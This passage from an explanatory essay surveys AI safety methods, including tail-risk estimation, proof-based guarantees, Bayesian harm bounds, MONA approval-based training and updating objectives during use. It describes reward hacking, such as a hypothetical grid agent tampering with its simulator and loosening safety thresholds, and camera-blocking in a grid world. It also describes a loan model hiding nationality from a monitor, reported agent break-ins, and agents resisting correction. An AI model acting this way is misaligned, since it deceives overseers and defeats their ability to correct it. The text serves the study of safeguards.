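| Worst 1% of years, blackout counted as one outage | 40 | 11 |
| Average loss, blackout counted as 100,000 outages | 40 | 1,010 |
| Worst 1% of years, blackout counted as 100,000 outages | 50 | 100,010 |

If a blackout is scored with the engineers' figure, judging by the worst 1% of years instead of the average makes the case against loosening the thresholds about a hundred times stronger. But if a blackout is scored as just one more outage, the agent loosens them under either rule, because even the worst years after the change score better than an ordinary year before it.

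CVaR is also hard to estimate. In 10,000 simulated runs, only ten belong to the worst 0.1%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use a method that learns from moderately large losses as well. It takes every loss above some threshold u, fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, and extrapolates:

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

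Here σ is the scale of the excesses over u, ξ measures how heavy the tail is, and s is the share of losses above u divided by the share of cases in the tail of interest. Suppose u is 100, 5% of losses exceed it, and σ is 20. The average of the worst 0.1% of losses is then about 198 if ξ is close to zero and about 450 if ξ is 0.4.

Earlier work had to recalculate this estimate separately for every parameter of the policy, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin found a way to compute the effect of all parameters at once. They tested it on simulated hedging, where a policy tries to offset the risk of market movements. In normal conditions, policies trained with the extrapolation behaved much like policies trained on the plain average of the worst runs, but they lost less in extreme scenarios.

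The extrapolation assumes that enormous losses follow the same pattern as large ones, which is plausible for markets. On the grid, loosening the thresholds makes moderate losses rarer, so a curve fitted to years without a blackout would make the grid look safer after the change. A good simulator could provide the missing data on blackouts, but this agent has tampered with the simulator.

### Proofs against a written specification

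Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems, because testers may miss serious failures. They propose that such systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

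An agent must be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, which is not true of many rewards. For example, if the specification requires the yearly chance of a blackout to be below one in 100,000, the agent gains nothing by lowering it further. This reduces the incentive to go to extremes, though a separate reward may still create a strong one.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect, through causal models audited by experts, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. At the top of the scale, no model is needed, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from people's informal judgements to a full account of everything people might want in any context.

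If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.1% gives a probability of only 37%, while an ε of 0.001% gives 99%. The model therefore has to be extremely reliable for long tasks, but it can be imprecise. For example, grid operators are hard to predict, so a model of the grid could include any operator behaviour within a broad range, and the proof would have to cover all of it.

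#### Where an unforeseen harm reappears

A correct proof can fail to rule out an unforeseen harm because the specification omits the harm or because the world model is wrong. If the grid's specification covers voltage and the number of outages but not their size, a plan that causes one large blackout can still be proved safe. If the specification does cover blackouts but the model assumes that sensors report true readings, the agent can recalibrate the sensors and still pass the safety check. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that bears on the specification, but nobody can directly check that it includes an effect nobody has thought of.

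A cautious model helps with some of these cases. If the model allows sensors to return any value, the proof covers recalibration even though nobody anticipated it. But the verifier can then no longer approve many useful actions, because it is hard to prove that anything is safe when sensor readings are arbitrary.

The specification has no equally simple remedy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an easily measured stand-in for harm is subject to Goodhart's law, and that learned specifications inherit the ambiguity of learned rewards. Even a proof that an agent values the right things can be too weak. In an example by Cross and colleagues, an objective rises with both the number of meals a kitchen prepares and the satisfaction of its customers, yet the highest-scoring plan sacrifices satisfaction completely.

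One objection to the programme is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to model. The first reply seems right. The second shows at most that people could predict what the AI will cause, but they would still have to recognise it as harmful.

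#### Proofs about the surrounding software

In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took specialists a lot of work. AI systems have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, so the verifier is probably no longer the hardest part. Some of the most practical proposals avoid the other two problems by proving only a narrow property, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

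*Containment Verification* (2026) takes this approach with AI agents. It treats the AI model as a component that may return any action, and proves that the software between the model and outside systems enforces the specified boundary whichever action the model returns. The demonstration uses PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the reward, the training or the model's intentions. On the grid, such a layer could block every attempt to change a safety threshold. But it enforces only the boundaries that somebody specified, so an agent allowed to adjust sensors for legitimate maintenance could still cause the same blackout. The guarantee also holds only if the deployed system matches the one in the proof. In several of the break-ins described earlier, Claude had internet access because of a configuration mistake, and a proof that left out the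 configuration would not have helped.

### Upper bounds on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the single world model with many theories and check each proposed action just before the agent takes it. Each theory predicts the observations and the chance that an action leads to harm. The system updates the theories' weights by Bayes' rule and rejects the action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts the chance of harm above a limit.

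To decide which theories are plausible enough, the system ranks them by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories about loosening the thresholds:

| Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Kept at α = 0.05 | Kept at α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.0001% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
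| 8% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 60% | No | Yes |

The weighted average of the predictions is about 1.6%, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 2% limit would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses the highest prediction among the kept theories, which is 5% at the larger α and 60% at the smaller one, so it blocks the action at both values.

Under the theorem, if α is below δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance predicted by any kept theory. This holds for every action at every time, even if conditions change. The reasoning and the drawback are similar to those for the pessimistic agent in the previous section. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million. An α that small keeps so many theories that at least one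 probably predicts disaster from almost any action.

The team's experiment shows the same tension. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options, learned about their payoffs, and caused an "explosion" if a payoff was too high. With a small α, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent rarely caused explosions but earned little. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values sometimes gave better results and sometimes worse ones than a guardrail that averaged the predictions. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory failed often when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93% risk of at least one explosion.

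#### Recorded harm and actual harm

This method doesn't require anyone to define harm. But the theories' account of harm has to be inferred from data, and Bengio and colleagues leave the process that produces this data to future work. They do analyse what happens when that process fails. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and a rival predicts when somebody records harm. While the records are accurate, the two make the same predictions, and their relative weights stay fixed. If the records become wrong, the evidence starts to favour the rival.

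With a small enough α, the system keeps both theories until the records first fail, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm. On the grid, this could stop the agent from rewriting the simulator. The guardrail gives much less protection if the records have always missed a certain kind of harm, because the evidence has favoured the rival theory from the beginning.

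The method is not yet a working safeguard. Besides excessive caution, Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to calculate the weights, how to find the most alarming plausible theory quickly enough, and how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. They would also have to approximate the bound with neural networks, and an agent that proposes actions might then find loopholes in the risk estimate, as agents already do with learned rewards.

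### Approving actions before their results are known

A person can also judge the actions themselves. The theorem about fixed objectives that score outcomes doesn't apply to this approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a version for reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits an action with the reward it earns immediately and with everything that follows. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

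ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + approval

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be in the long run, without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

Loosening the grid's thresholds prevents 30 outages a year, or about 0.08 a day. If each day is one step, ordinary training over a year gives the change about 30 points, while MONA gives it 0.08 points plus or minus the engineers' approval. An engineer who mildly dislikes changes to safety settings could therefore prevent the change without foreseeing a blackout. Rewriting the simulator earns nothing until the next test, so under MONA the agent has no reason to do it unless an engineer approves.

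According to the underlying theorem, a MONA agent gains nothing by influencing later situations or rewards. But it still gains by making its current action look good to the overseer.

#### Three experiments

The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests measured their correctness but not their thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

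In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality in the summary without a monitor detecting it. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances in more doubtful terms. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

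The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They still warn that training against a weak monitor can select for misbehaviour that the monitor misses, much as weak antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

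The third setting was a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking a camera with a box. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA.

#### Approval that depends on results

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval given to the agent's summary was the reward that decision earned. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would take nationality into account. This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that people give better feedback after seeing how things turned out. Hindsight makes a judgement better informed, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence what the judge will see. For future superhuman systems,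 Farquhar and colleagues prefer approval based on foresight, with other methods to catch bad individual actions.

Developers who can't ask a person about every action would have to train a model to approve actions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt at this. In the original team's data, agents given ordinary training used the camera trick in 91.5% of cases. The agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never used it and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a learned approver also never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and it was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely completes the task in any way has had little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

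#### What approval costs

MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. For example, an overseer would probably not have approved in advance the move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which baffled the best human players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues still expect MONA to do better than imitation, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced. The overseer can also consult experts or a prediction market, but their forecasts may correctly give an action a high reward without revealing that the action cheats.

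The method also doesn't prevent a bad action that earns its reward in a single step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Each step must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Nobody knows how small that is for very capable agents. The method also wouldn't correct the grid operators' earlier mistake. If they think loosened thresholds are a harmless way to prevent outages, they will approve them.

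In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They expected this to change as systems became more capable. Since then, agents have broken into real companies, and in some cases no one noticed for months.

### Changing the objective during use

Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep updating the objective while the agent works, rather than fixing it in advance. This could help because the designers can respond to what they see the agent doing, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and find evidence in its surroundings of what people want.

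In the simple case of Marklund and colleagues' theorem, waiting to see which outcomes are attainable removes almost all of the information requirement. Unlike the other methods in this section, updating doesn't obviously limit what the agent can achieve, apart from the time it spends waiting for answers. But they don't prove when updating prevents catastrophe, and leave that to future work.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe one formal version, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI therefore does best by watching, asking and accepting correction. It still needs a model of how the person's behaviour reflects their preferences, and if that model is wrong, the AI can infer the wrong reward, as an ordinary reward learner can.

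Updating also has to happen in time. With the thresholds loosened, the yearly chance of a blackout is 1%. The total risk is less than 0.1% if an engineer notices and corrects the objective within a month, but nearly 10% if that takes ten years. Even slow correction helps when danger accumulates gradually, but not when one action does irreversible damage at once, unless the agent asks beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that capable agents might prevent their own correction, either by actively resisting it or by spreading to more places than anyone can reach.
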